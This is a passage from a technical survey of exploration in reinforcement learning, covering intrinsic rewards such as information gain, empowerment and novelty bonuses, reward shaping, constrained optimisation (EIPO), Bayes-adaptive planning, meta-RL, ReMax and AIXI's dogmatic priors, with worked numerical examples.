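In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent that has no extrinsic reward and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. One version of this knowledge-seeking agent maximises surprise, and the other maximises information gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the two are equivalent when the environment is deterministic. Suppose each environment the agent considers possible allows only one next observation, and the agent sees an observation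 to which it gave probability 1/8. The surprise is 3 bits. The observation also rules out environments with a total probability of 7/8 and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 8, so the information gain is also 3 bits.

As with the coins, noise distracts the version that seeks surprise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that the version based on information gain doesn't treat noise as information. This version also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because being stuck would cut off later information. Since it values only information, it has no reason to avoid damage from which it could learn a lot.

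These agents are theoretical ideals that keep exact posteriors over an enormous range of possible environments. VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) approximates the idea with a neural network in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. After each step, the program estimates how far the new observation would shift these distributions. It then adds η times the divergence between the new and old distributions to the extrinsic reward.

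This requires twice as many parameters as an ordinary network and an extra calculation for every observation. To save time, Houthooft and colleagues treat the weights as independent and estimate each shift with a single optimisation step. They also divide each gain by a median from recent runs, so a typical step earns about the same bonus late in training as early on, even if the agent is learning far less. They argue that once the model has learned everything, all steps earn about the same bonus, so it no longer favours any of them.

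On simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley, VIME did much better than random variation in the controls, which almost never reached the goal. On the Doom maze with the 270-step start, Pathak and colleagues report an average score of 46 per cent for VIME and 100 per cent for ICM. These scores are weak evidence about which reward is better, because the two methods used different learning algorithms and the VIME result came from another group's paper.

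Even a reward for exact information gain can lead an agent away from its task. The first toss of a coin of unknown bias yields 0.28 bits of information, whether or not the bias matters to the task. In a warehouse full of such coins, the agent could keep earning reward for a very long time by learning true but useless facts. Unlike information-directed sampling, VIME rewards this information as much as any other.

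### Influence over future observations

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards the agent for being able to influence what it will observe. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, define it for a sequence of n actions that the agent chooses in advance:

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(a_1,\ldots,a_n;\,o_n)$$

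Here o_n is the observation after the last action, and the maximum is over all ways of randomising the sequence. Mutual information measures how much that observation reveals about the actions.

If a TV has four buttons and each brings up its own fixed picture, an agent's empowerment for a single press is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every button brings up a random picture, empowerment is zero, so this noisy TV does not attract the agent. But the first TV still provides 2 bits of empowerment after the agent has learned what each button does. Viteri and colleagues construct an example in which an agent maximising empowerment keeps a responsive display switched on and gives up its only chance to learn an unknown fact about its environment.

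Exact calculation also requires much more computation as the sequences get longer. With four actions and ten steps, there are more than a million sequences to consider in every state.

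## What an added bonus does to the agent's objective

A bonus changes the agent's objective, so the policy that maximises reward plus bonus may do badly at the task. The agent may also collect the bonus without learning much, if the bonus measures something other than how much there is to learn.

### When the bonus is worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is three steps from a goal in a corridor. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so going straight there is worth 0.9² = 0.81. A screen in the corridor shows a new random picture at every step, and the agent gets a bonus of 0.15 for each step it spends watching. Watching forever is worth 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, so the best policy for the combined reward never reaches the goal. More training won't help, because the agent is already maximising its objective. Any permanent bonus above 0.081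 per step has the same effect.

A bonus that fades does much less harm. If the Nth picture gives a bonus of 0.15/√N, waiting one more step is worthwhile only while the bonus exceeds 0.081. The agent watches three pictures and then leaves for the goal, and in later episodes it goes straight there. But prediction errors on a noisy TV never fade, and neither does Never Give Up's episodic bonus.

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a similar trap in a small grid world. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top of the map. Each episode, dots appeared at new random places in a corridor at the bottom, so RND's novelty bonus never ran out there. Over five runs, agents with the bonus earned less task reward on average than agents without one.

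### Bonuses that cancel out

One kind of added reward never changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how designers can give a learner hints through extra rewards, a practice called reward shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

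Over a whole run, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each later state's potential appears twice with the same weight, once added on arrival and once subtracted on departure. Only the starting state's potential is left, and no policy can change that. (If the episode can end, the final state needs a potential of zero, or something would be left over there too.)

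Suppose the spot in front of the screen has a potential of 2, every other state has 0, and the agent starts outside the corridor. The agent gets a bonus of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for stepping in front of the screen. Each further step there gives a bonus of −0.2, which adds up to −1.8 after discounting if the agent stays forever. If it leaves on the next step instead, it gets −2, which is also −1.8 after discounting by one step. The bonuses total zero in either case, so the goal remains the best choice.

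Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless a change to the rewards comes from a potential or only multiplies them all by a positive constant, it can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who wants to make any other change therefore has to know something about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential.

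Shaping still affects how the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards has the same effect on a learner's updates as adding the potential to its initial value estimates. The potential is therefore a guess about which states are good, and the agent can correct it through experience. If the designer knows roughly how far each state is from the goal, a potential based on that distance sends the agent in the right direction sooner.

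Novelty bonuses usually don't have this form. Without discounting, a bonus derived from a potential Φ sums to zero over any loop that returns the agent to its starting state. A bonus of β/√N, where N is a visit count, is always positive, so the agent earns something on the same loop. This bonus also depends on the agent's record of visits, while Φ depends only on the state.

A designer could include the record in the state and give unfamiliar places a high potential. But later penalties would cancel each bonus, so the bonuses and penalties would add up to the same total under every policy. A bonus that can't change which policy is best can't make exploring better than not exploring. It can only influence what the agent tries while it is still learning.

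### Limiting the bonus during training

A useful novelty bonus changes the agent's objective, so engineers try to remove its effect before it does harm. The simplest way is to reduce the bonus's weight during training until only the task's reward is left. This restores the original objective, but engineers have to guess in advance how long exploration will take. If the bonus is gone before the agent has found the task's reward, the agent loses its incentive to explore.

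Another way is to train separate policies for exploring and exploiting, as Never Give Up does, but the exploiting policy may learn little from data from states it would never visit. Some methods therefore add a penalty that keeps the two policies similar.

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), turns the problem into one of constrained optimisation:

$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_E(\pi')$$

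J_E is the return from the task's reward alone and J_{E+I} is the return with the bonus included. The agent may collect any amount of bonus, provided it does as well at the task as any policy could. In the corridor, it would have to go to the goal.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task's reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. The policy with the bonus maximises

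$$(1+\alpha)\,r^E + r^I$$

where r^E is the task's reward and r^I is the bonus. If this policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, the program raises α, which makes the task count for more. If it earns more, the program lowers α. The two policies take turns collecting data, and each learns from what the other collected. In the grid world, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, then levelled off as the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million. The constraint is only as good as the task-only policy, though. If that policy is stuck on a mediocre strategy, matching it is easy and proves little.

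Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND's bonus on 61 Atari games. Ordinary RND had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating an agent trained on the game's score alone, so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. For EIPO, the probability was 0.65, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. A method with separate, similar policies but no constraint did no better against the score-only agent than RND with rescaled game scores.

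EIPO kept RND's advantage on the games where the bonus helps. It averaged 436 on those games, in units based on the score-only agent's results, compared with 427 for RND with rescaled scores. But EIPO's confidence interval ran from 109 to 875, so the difference is no evidence that it explores better. Its main benefit is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance whether a bonus will help in a particular game.

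Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for RND on a smaller set of games, and none worked well in all of them. Making the bonus about as large as the game's reward helped greatly in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. The best weight can also change during training. In most games α rose over time, but in Carnival it fell near the end, giving the bonus more weight just as the score jumped. A schedule that only reduced the bonus could not have made that change. EIPO improved results less consistently when it used the bonus from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, perhaps because that bonus is worse or because EIPO's settings need adjusting for each kind of bonus.

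### Exploration goals that no fixed reward can express

Sometimes there is no task yet, and the designer just wants the agent to cover its environment. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, expressed this as making the agent's visits as even as possible across states. If d_π(s) is the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted, the objective is

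$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\ln d_\pi(s)$$

Unlike the entropy bonus on actions, this objective spreads out the states the agent reaches, which can require very deliberate actions.

Suppose a robot chooses one of two rooms each morning and stays there all day. Its visits are most even if it picks each room half the time. No fixed pair of rewards makes even visiting the only optimal behaviour. If one room has a higher reward, the best policy is to go there every day, and if the rewards are equal, all policies tie. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives the general reason. For any fixed reward per state and action, some policy without randomness is optimal, but for an entropy goal there may be no such policy.

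A reward that changes during training solves this problem. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a mixture of policies and estimates how often the mixture visits each state. It then sets the reward for each state to the slope of the objective at those visit shares:

$$r(s) = -\ln d(s) - 1$$

The algorithm finds the best policy for this reward, adds it to the mixture with a small weight, and repeats with new rewards. If the robot's mixture goes left 90 per cent of the time, the rewards are −0.89 for the left room and 1.30 for the right, so the next policy always goes right. Adding that policy with a weight of 0.1 makes the mixture go left 81 per cent of the time. As this continues, the split approaches 50/50.

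At the start of a run, the agent picks one policy at random from the finished mixture and follows it throughout. If an engineer kept only the last policy, the robot would always go to the same room.

Hazan and colleagues proved that their algorithm can get within any chosen error of the maximum entropy. For smooth objectives, the number of planning problems it must solve doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth when some states have almost no visits, and correcting for this makes the bound depend on the number of states. For 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula gives about 25 million planning problems, far too many for it to be a practical guide.

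Zahavy and colleagues extended the idea to every goal that amounts to minimising a convex function of the visit shares. They describe training as a game in which one player sets the rewards according to the visits so far and the other learns a policy for those rewards. If both have low regret, the average of the policies approaches the best solution, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can be the second player, which the researchers proved for an adapted version of UCRL2. Count-based bonuses also change the reward as visits accumulate, but usually without such a guarantee about the average of the policies.

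An agent that spreads its visits as evenly as possible can still fail to learn about its environment. Viteri and colleagues describe an environment with a hidden setting and two rooms. One action takes the agent to the room that matches the setting, and the other takes it to a random room. The agent then stays there for good. To make its visits as even as possible in each version of the environment, the agent must take the second action. It then never learns the setting, which the first action would have revealed at once.

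### An alarm that may never ring

In their October 2026 preprint, Viteri and colleagues ask more generally whether an agent that perfectly maximises an intrinsic reward will explore. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on, showing a digit that depends on the button pressed and a colour chosen by a fair coin flip. The agent already knows how the display works and can hear the alarm in both modes.

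Policy A counts as exploring at least as well as policy B if a program could turn a long enough record from A into a record with the same probabilities as one from B. The program may use random numbers, but it has no information about when or whether the alarm will ring. It must work to any required accuracy for every possible ringing time, and also if the alarm never rings.

An inspecting agent's record passes this test against any other policy. The program copies the alarm observations and generates the display from random numbers, which it can do because the display's rule is known. The program can't produce an inspecting agent's record from a playing agent's, because the alarm may still ring later, however long the playing agent has heard nothing. It can only guess what inspection would have revealed, and in the worst world it is wrong with probability one half. For an agent that inspects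 with probability s, the probability of error is (1 − s)/2, so the record is fully informative only when s = 1.

Several common rewards lead the agent to skip inspection:

- The count-based reward in the example is one over the square root of one plus the number of times the agent has seen the same observation. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, while the display keeps producing different ones. Over 100 steps, an inspecting agent can earn at most 22, and a playing agent can always get at least 24. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, the best policy never inspects.
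- With a reward for surprise, the first observation earns an average of 2 bits in either mode. From then on, the display's coin flips earn the playing agent another bit each time. It therefore never inspects, at any discount factor below 1.
- Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the agent can control the next digit and zero when the display is off, so maximising it also means keeping the display on.

In each of these failures, the agent has found the best policy for its reward, so poor training isn't the cause. The preprint also covers two objectives that reward varied behaviour, in separate small environments. Under the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and outcomes, the best policy takes the informative action a third of the time. Under Diversity Is All You Need, which rewards skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach, the best policies take it at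 most half the time.

### Rewards for changes in belief

Information gain does better because the agent learns nothing new about the alarm from the display. Brier gain, the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probabilities for the possible worlds, also does better. In the example, the agent gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, a quarter to one that rings at the first opportunity, an eighth to one that rings at the second, and so on. With these beliefs, both rewards make inspection the best choice for any finite horizon and any discount factor below 1.

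Without a horizon or discounting, the advantage disappears because every policy earns a total of 2 bits of information gain, or 2/3 of Brier gain. A playing agent that has waited through ten silent opportunities assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to the alarm still ringing, and its remaining uncertainty shrinks towards zero. On average over its beliefs, it eventually learns almost everything. But the criterion requires accuracy in every world, including one where the alarm rings at the eleventh opportunity. Someone who trusts the agent's initial probabilities may reasonably find this requirement too strict.

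This gap can't arise if there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 then applies to any reward whose undiscounted sum is the expected increase in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. Such a score rises on average whenever new evidence changes the beliefs. Information gain and Brier gain are two such rewards. Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better always earns strictly more reward.

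The proof relies on the smallest probability that the agent gives to any world. If that is 0.01 and the average error is 0.001, the error in any single world is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. With infinitely many worlds, there is no smallest probability to divide by. The theorem doesn't cover discounting either. Suppose an agent must choose between learning one bit now and waiting ten steps to learn both that bit and a second one. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.70 bits, so the agent takes the single bit now.

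Not every reward for changing beliefs meets the theorem's conditions. In another example, the unknown world is a string of four fair bits. One initial action reveals all four at once. The other reveals the first three, one at a time, and the agent can never learn the fourth. Besides information gain and Brier gain, Viteri and colleagues tested two rewards that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had proposed for knowledge-seeking agents. The absolute reward adds up how far each world's probability moves, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. The undiscounted totals are:

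| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

With the Hellinger or absolute reward, the agent chooses to learn less, and still does at discount factors down to 0.9. Information gain and Brier gain work like differences in a potential defined on the agent's beliefs. The intermediate values cancel on average, so the expected total depends only on how much the agent knows at the end. The Hellinger and absolute rewards also depend on the path the beliefs take, and three small changes in belief can add up to a larger reward than one large change. Yet both rewards made inspection the best choice on the alarm, even without discounting, so success in one environment doesn't guarantee success in another.

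### A score that can't be computed in general

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rises when exploration strictly improves, even with infinitely many worlds. They list experiments that an agent could carry out, choosing the list so that it comes arbitrarily close to every finite experiment. For each experiment j, ℓ_j(π) is the error that remains when a program reproduces it from ever longer records of policy π. The score is

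$$J_w(\pi) = 1 - \sum_{j\ge 1} w_j\,\ell_j(\pi)$$

where the weights w_j are positive and add up to 1. If a policy can reproduce every experiment, it gets the maximum score of 1.

In some environments, no policy minimises every error at once. Suppose there are two unknown bits and the agent can look at only one. If it looks at the first with probability s, the remaining error is (1 − s)/2 on the first bit and s/2 on the second, so lowering one raises the other. The weights on the two errors then determine which value of s scores highest, so the designer still has to decide what is worth knowing.

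No algorithm can compute this score to any desired accuracy for every policy. For example, an agent with a button that reveals an unknown bit could run a computer program one step at a time and press the button only if the program halts. If the program halts, the agent's record will eventually be as informative as if it had pressed the button at once. Otherwise, the record will be no better than if the agent had never pressed it. An algorithm that could compute the score accurately could distinguish these cases and so determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. The same argument applies to any other score that respects the criterion and gives more credit for revealing the bit than for waiting forever. It does not rule out algorithms that choose good policies in restricted settings.

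The preprint includes a small test of computable versions on 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues calculated the best three-step policies for several objectives and measured how well the resulting records could reproduce four-step experiments. A version that minimised the average reproduction error beat Brier gain in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two, but they designed this comparison after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark, with a pass mark set beforehand, a related objective never beat Brier gain, tying five times and losing five. They don't claim a broad practical advantage.

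The mathematical results come with formal proofs in Lean, but the environments are tiny and the agents optimise exactly. A real learner may see much during training that its final policy would never look for, so training with the reward may still be useful even if the optimum is poor. The criterion also doesn't account for what the information is for, so it ranks inspection above play even if nobody will ever need to know whether the alarm will ring.

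## Exploration that follows from maximising reward alone

The diner explored without a bonus, by maximising the number of good meals she could expect over her whole stay. An agent can reason this way in any environment where it can work out how each possible observation would change its beliefs.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The trick is to make the agent's beliefs part of the state. The agent can't tell what an action will show it, but it has a probability for each observation and can compute the posterior it would then hold. It therefore knows the transition probabilities of this enlarged problem, which researchers call a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and can solve it by planning alone. If s is the ordinary state and b the agent's beliefs, the best value it can expect is

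$$V(s,b)=\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{r,s'\mid s,a,b}\big[\,r+\gamma\,V(s',b')\,\big]$$

The expectation averages over all the environments the agent considers possible, and b′ is the agent's posterior after it sees the reward r and the next state s′. A policy that achieves this value is Bayes-optimal. Information matters only through V(s′, b′), because an agent that knows more can choose better later.

For the diner, the enlarged state consists of w good and l bad meals at the new restaurant and the n evenings she has left. The old restaurant is worth 0.6 an evening and teaches her nothing, so once she prefers it she may as well stay there. With V₀ = 0,

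$$V_n(w,l)=\max\Big\{0.6\,n,\;\; p\,\big[1+V_{n-1}(w{+}1,l)\big]+(1-p)\,V_{n-1}(w,l{+}1)\Big\},\qquad p=\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

She solves this from the last evening backwards. With one evening left, she takes the better odds, 0.6 against 0.5.

With two nights left, the expected reward from trying the new place tonight is 0.5. Half the time the meal is good, and she returns tomorrow for an expected reward of 2/3. Otherwise she goes back to the old place for 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.3 = 1.133, less than the 1.2 she would get by eating at the old place both nights.

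With three evenings left, she could try the new restaurant. If the first meal is good, she would stay after a second good meal and return to the old place after a bad one, so the remaining two evenings are worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367. If the first meal is bad, she would spend both remaining evenings at the old place, which is worth 1.2. Each first outcome has probability 1/2, so trying the new restaurant is worth 0.5 + 0.683 + 0.6 = 1.783, still slightly less than the 1.8 she would expect from three evenings at the old place.

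With four evenings left, the last three are worth 2.067 after a good first meal and 1.8 after a bad one. Weighting these equally and adding the expected 0.5 from the first meal gives 0.5 + 1.033 + 0.9 = 2.433, so the new restaurant is the better choice.

| Evenings left | Old restaurant throughout | New restaurant first, then the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 |
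| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 |

With four evenings, her simpler plan, which let her change her mind only once, only breaks even. The extra 0.033 comes from the one case in six where the first meal is good and the second is bad. Her estimate is then back at 0.5, so she gains 0.1 on each of the last two evenings by leaving.

The same calculation can produce deep exploration. In the example of the boat on the grid, the chest is equally likely to hold a reward of 1 or −1. Suppose the agent already knows how to steer, and the movement penalties for a trip to the chest total 0.01. With one episode left, the trip is worth −0.01 on average, so the agent stays away. With two episodes left, the first trip is still worth −0.01 on average, but there is an even chance that the agent finds the reward of 1 and can make a second trip worth 0.99. The expected total is 0.485, so the agent makes the first trip. This exploration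 happens only if the objective adds up reward over both episodes.

### Why exact planning is intractable

One unknown arm is an easy case because its record can take only 5,151 forms over 100 pulls, and a computer can quickly fill in a table of them all. In an MDP, the agent has to keep a record for every action in every state. With 20 states and two actions, it needs 800 counts, one for each possible transition. Each further step of planning multiplies the number of possible histories by 40, because the agent can take either action and land in any of the 20 states. Planning ten steps ahead therefore involves about 10^16 histories.

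A planner that knows its MDP doesn't have to evaluate every history separately, because many histories lead to the same state and it has to evaluate that state only once. When the state also includes the agent's beliefs, an agent that returns to a familiar place after a new observation is in a new state. The Gittins index avoids this problem for independent arms, but not in an MDP, where each action changes what the agent can try next.

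### Training a network to act on its beliefs

Meta-reinforcement learning replaces the planning with training on many related tasks. In RL², a method by Duan and colleagues, a recurrent network plays several episodes in a randomly drawn environment. The network receives its latest action and reward along with each observation. It carries a memory from step to step and from one episode to the next, and loses it only when the environment changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes.

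The distribution of training environments serves as the prior, and the network's memory as the posterior. With perfect training and enough memory, the network would act Bayes-optimally for that distribution.

VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) separates the beliefs from the policy. One network, trained by predicting transitions and rewards, summarises the history as a mean and a variance for a few hidden numbers that describe the current environment. The policy receives the ordinary state and this summary, much like the pair (s, b) in the exact formula.

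Both methods need a lot of data because the benefit of exploring can be tiny compared with the chance variation between runs. In the four-evening problem, trying the new restaurant adds 0.033 good meals on average, while chance makes the total vary by about one meal. Comparing the two plans by simulation would take about 7,700 stays under each before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Any error in the training distribution also carries over to the policy. If every new restaurant in training were terrible, the network would learn never to try one.

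### Three conditions, one of them doubtful

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to find out what an agent needs in order to explore under a purely greedy objective. They proposed three conditions:

- The environment must recur, so that what the agent learns early is useful later.
- The agent must have enough memory to keep what it learned.
- Training must credit early actions for rewards that arrive much later.

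The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate. The tests were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in it, where the agent earned more for reaching the goal sooner. After each episode, the environment changed with probability 1/n, so each environment lasted n episodes on average.

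The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent that knows the environment gets 1:

| Average episodes per environment | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

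Shrinking the memory had a similar effect. In the bandit, the agent scored 0.55 with a memory of 64 tokens (the units in which the model reads its record) but −0.05 with 32. Frozen Lake has longer episodes, and the score there fell at a larger memory size, from 0.67 with 1,024 tokens to 0.12 with 256.

These results are weaker evidence about exploration than they may look, because a low score doesn't show whether the agent stopped gathering information or merely couldn't use it. No agent can benefit from what it learned if the environment changes after every episode, or if it forgets everything. Even Thompson sampling scores about 0 when the environment changes that often. The agent's movements on Frozen Lake are more direct evidence. In one environment, over ten trials, it ranged widely in the first three episodes without reaching the goal, and later it concentrated on paths that led there.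 In some other trials it never found the goal or wasted its time walking into walls.

Rentschler and Roberts then removed the third condition by setting the discount factor between episodes to zero, so that the value of an arm included only its immediate reward. Surprisingly, the bandit agent did about as well as before. Its choices varied at first and settled as it gained experience. On Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, which is still well above random play.

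They attribute this to the model's estimates, which vary with the details of its record almost as if they were drawn from a posterior. An agent that picks the arm with the highest estimate is then doing something close to Thompson sampling. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and say they have no theory to establish it. A simpler mechanism may account for part of the result. A greedy agent that expects a reward of 1/2 from each untried arm lowers its estimate for an arm to 1/3 after one failure, so it moves on to another arm even though it places no value on information.

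The greedy agent also didn't collect its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated all of it in advance with uniformly random actions, so they supplied the across-episode exploration. The exploration that emerged was within-episode in the broad sense, spread over several rounds of one task. They also filled the agent's memory with random play before each test. On the 20-step chain, random data would almost never contain the reward, and an agent with a greedy objective could have learned nothing without it.

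### Scoring a policy by its best attempt

Nishimori and colleagues start from the observation that exploring makes sense only if the agent can try again. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of M independent tries, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about the actions' values μ:

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{A_1,\ldots,A_M\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{m}\,\mu_{A_m}\Big]$$

Suppose one of two arms is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent thinks arm 1 is the good one with probability 0.75. If it picks arm 1 with probability p on each try, it misses the good arm only when every try goes to the other one, so

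$$J_M(p)=0.75\,\big[1-(1-p)^M\big]+0.25\,\big[1-p^M\big]$$

For M = 1 the score is 0.25 + 0.5p, so the best policy always picks arm 1. For M = 2 it is 0.25 + 1.5p − p², which is highest at p = 0.75, where the score is 0.8125, compared with 0.75 for always picking arm 1. Thompson sampling would also choose arm 1 with probability 0.75. The best p is about 0.63 for M = 3 and approaches one half as M grows.

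In simulations of ten-armed bandits, ReMax had regret comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In a follow-up paper, Tong and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds when M = 2 and the agent samples from its posterior.

ReMax adds no bonus, but it does change the original objective. In the two-armed example, the policy with p = 0.75 has an average reward of 0.625 per pull, while always choosing arm 1 gives 0.75. ReMax still favours the first policy because it counts only the better of the two tries, so a bad try doesn't lower the score. Neither try uses the result of the other. A Bayes-adaptive agent with two pulls, whose rewards both count, would pull arm 1 and switch if it got no reward. Its expected total is 1.75, compared with 1.25 for two independent pulls at p = 0.75.

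The loss can be larger when one arm has a small chance of a high reward. In another of the paper's examples, arm 0 is always worth 2, while arm 1 is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The best policy for M = 2 picks arm 1 about 31 per cent of the time, although its average value is half that of arm 0. Best-of-M is the right objective if someone will make several attempts and keep the best, as in pass@k training of language models. If every result counts, it is instead a way to get exploration during training.

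The distortion can at least disappear by itself once the agent knows what each arm is worth. If it knows that arm 1 is worth 1 and arm 0 is worth 0, and it picks arm 1 with probability p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)^M. The best policy then always picks arm 1, whatever M is. An entropy bonus with a fixed weight would keep the policy partly random even with this knowledge.

Real retries in an MDP would require returning to the same state, which usually takes a simulator that can reset, so Nishimori and colleagues compare estimated action values instead. Their algorithm, RePPO, modifies PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The more an action's return is expected to exceed the best of M − 1 other draws from the policy, the more RePPO raises that action's probability. The formula also allows a fractional number of tries, m. In the two-armed example with known values, when p is 0.9, the slope of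 the objective is 1 for m = 1, about 0.76 for m = 1.2 and 0.2 for m = 2. A larger m therefore slows the policy's convergence even when the action values are already known.

On four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, RePPO did better over ten runs per game than PPO with either an entropy bonus or random network distillation. It did best when m, the "number of tries", was 1.2 to 1.4, and larger values did worse. Since these values are barely more than one, the slower convergence may explain much of the gain.

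The results on Craftax, a large survival game that requires long-term planning, are average percentages of the maximum reward over five runs of a billion steps:

| Method | No entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with state values | 9.31 | 11.66 |
| PPO with action values | 9.31 | 11.85 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 9.62 | 11.68 |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87 | – |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79 | – |

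RePPO matched the entropy bonus but didn't improve on it, and no method reached 12 per cent. These experiments also didn't use an explicit posterior. RePPO uses the drift in its value estimates during training as a measure of uncertainty, but nothing ensures that this drift reflects the agent's actual uncertainty. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that RePPO's behaviour looked more like random variation than deep exploration.

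### Stopping too soon, for good reason

At a discount factor of 0.75, the diner could rightly give up on a better restaurant after one bad meal. Economists call this incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know how much customers will buy at each price he could charge. Under the optimal policy, he may settle forever on a less profitable price.

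More patience doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the diner's discount factor is 0.99, so that she expects 99 more evenings after tonight, and her first three meals at the new restaurant are bad. She now expects a good meal there with probability 0.2, which is 0.4 lower than at the old restaurant. There is still a 2.6 per cent chance that the new restaurant is better. But even if one more visit revealed its exact quality, she could expect to gain only about 0.002 per evening, or 0.2 in all. Since this is less than the 0.4 she would give up tonight, she never goes back. A more patient diner would accept more bad meals before giving up, but at any discount factor below 1, enough bad meals would make her stop.

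### A belief the agent never tests

A bad prior can do much more damage than bad luck. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gives every computable environment some prior probability and maximises expected discounted reward. This makes it Bayes-optimal over that enormous class of environments, though no real computer could run it exactly. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that such a prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor.

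The construction starts with an ordinary prior over all these environments and a policy for the agent to follow. It then adds an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward after the first deviation. The "dogmatic" prior gives this environment a relative weight of 1 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent then believes the threat with probability 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Even if deviating would bring the maximum reward forever when the threat is false, the expected value of deviating is at most about 0.09. The agent therefore deviates only if it expects the chosen policy to earn less than that. If obeying is worth 0.2, the agent obeys. Obeying never produces evidence against the threat, because both hypotheses predict the same observations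 until the first deviation, so the probability stays at 0.91.

The diner would be in this position if she believed that eating anywhere but the old restaurant would probably get her barred from every restaurant in town. Years of dinners at the old restaurant would not change her mind. Even if her belief were false and easy to refute, she would be right, given that belief, never to test it.

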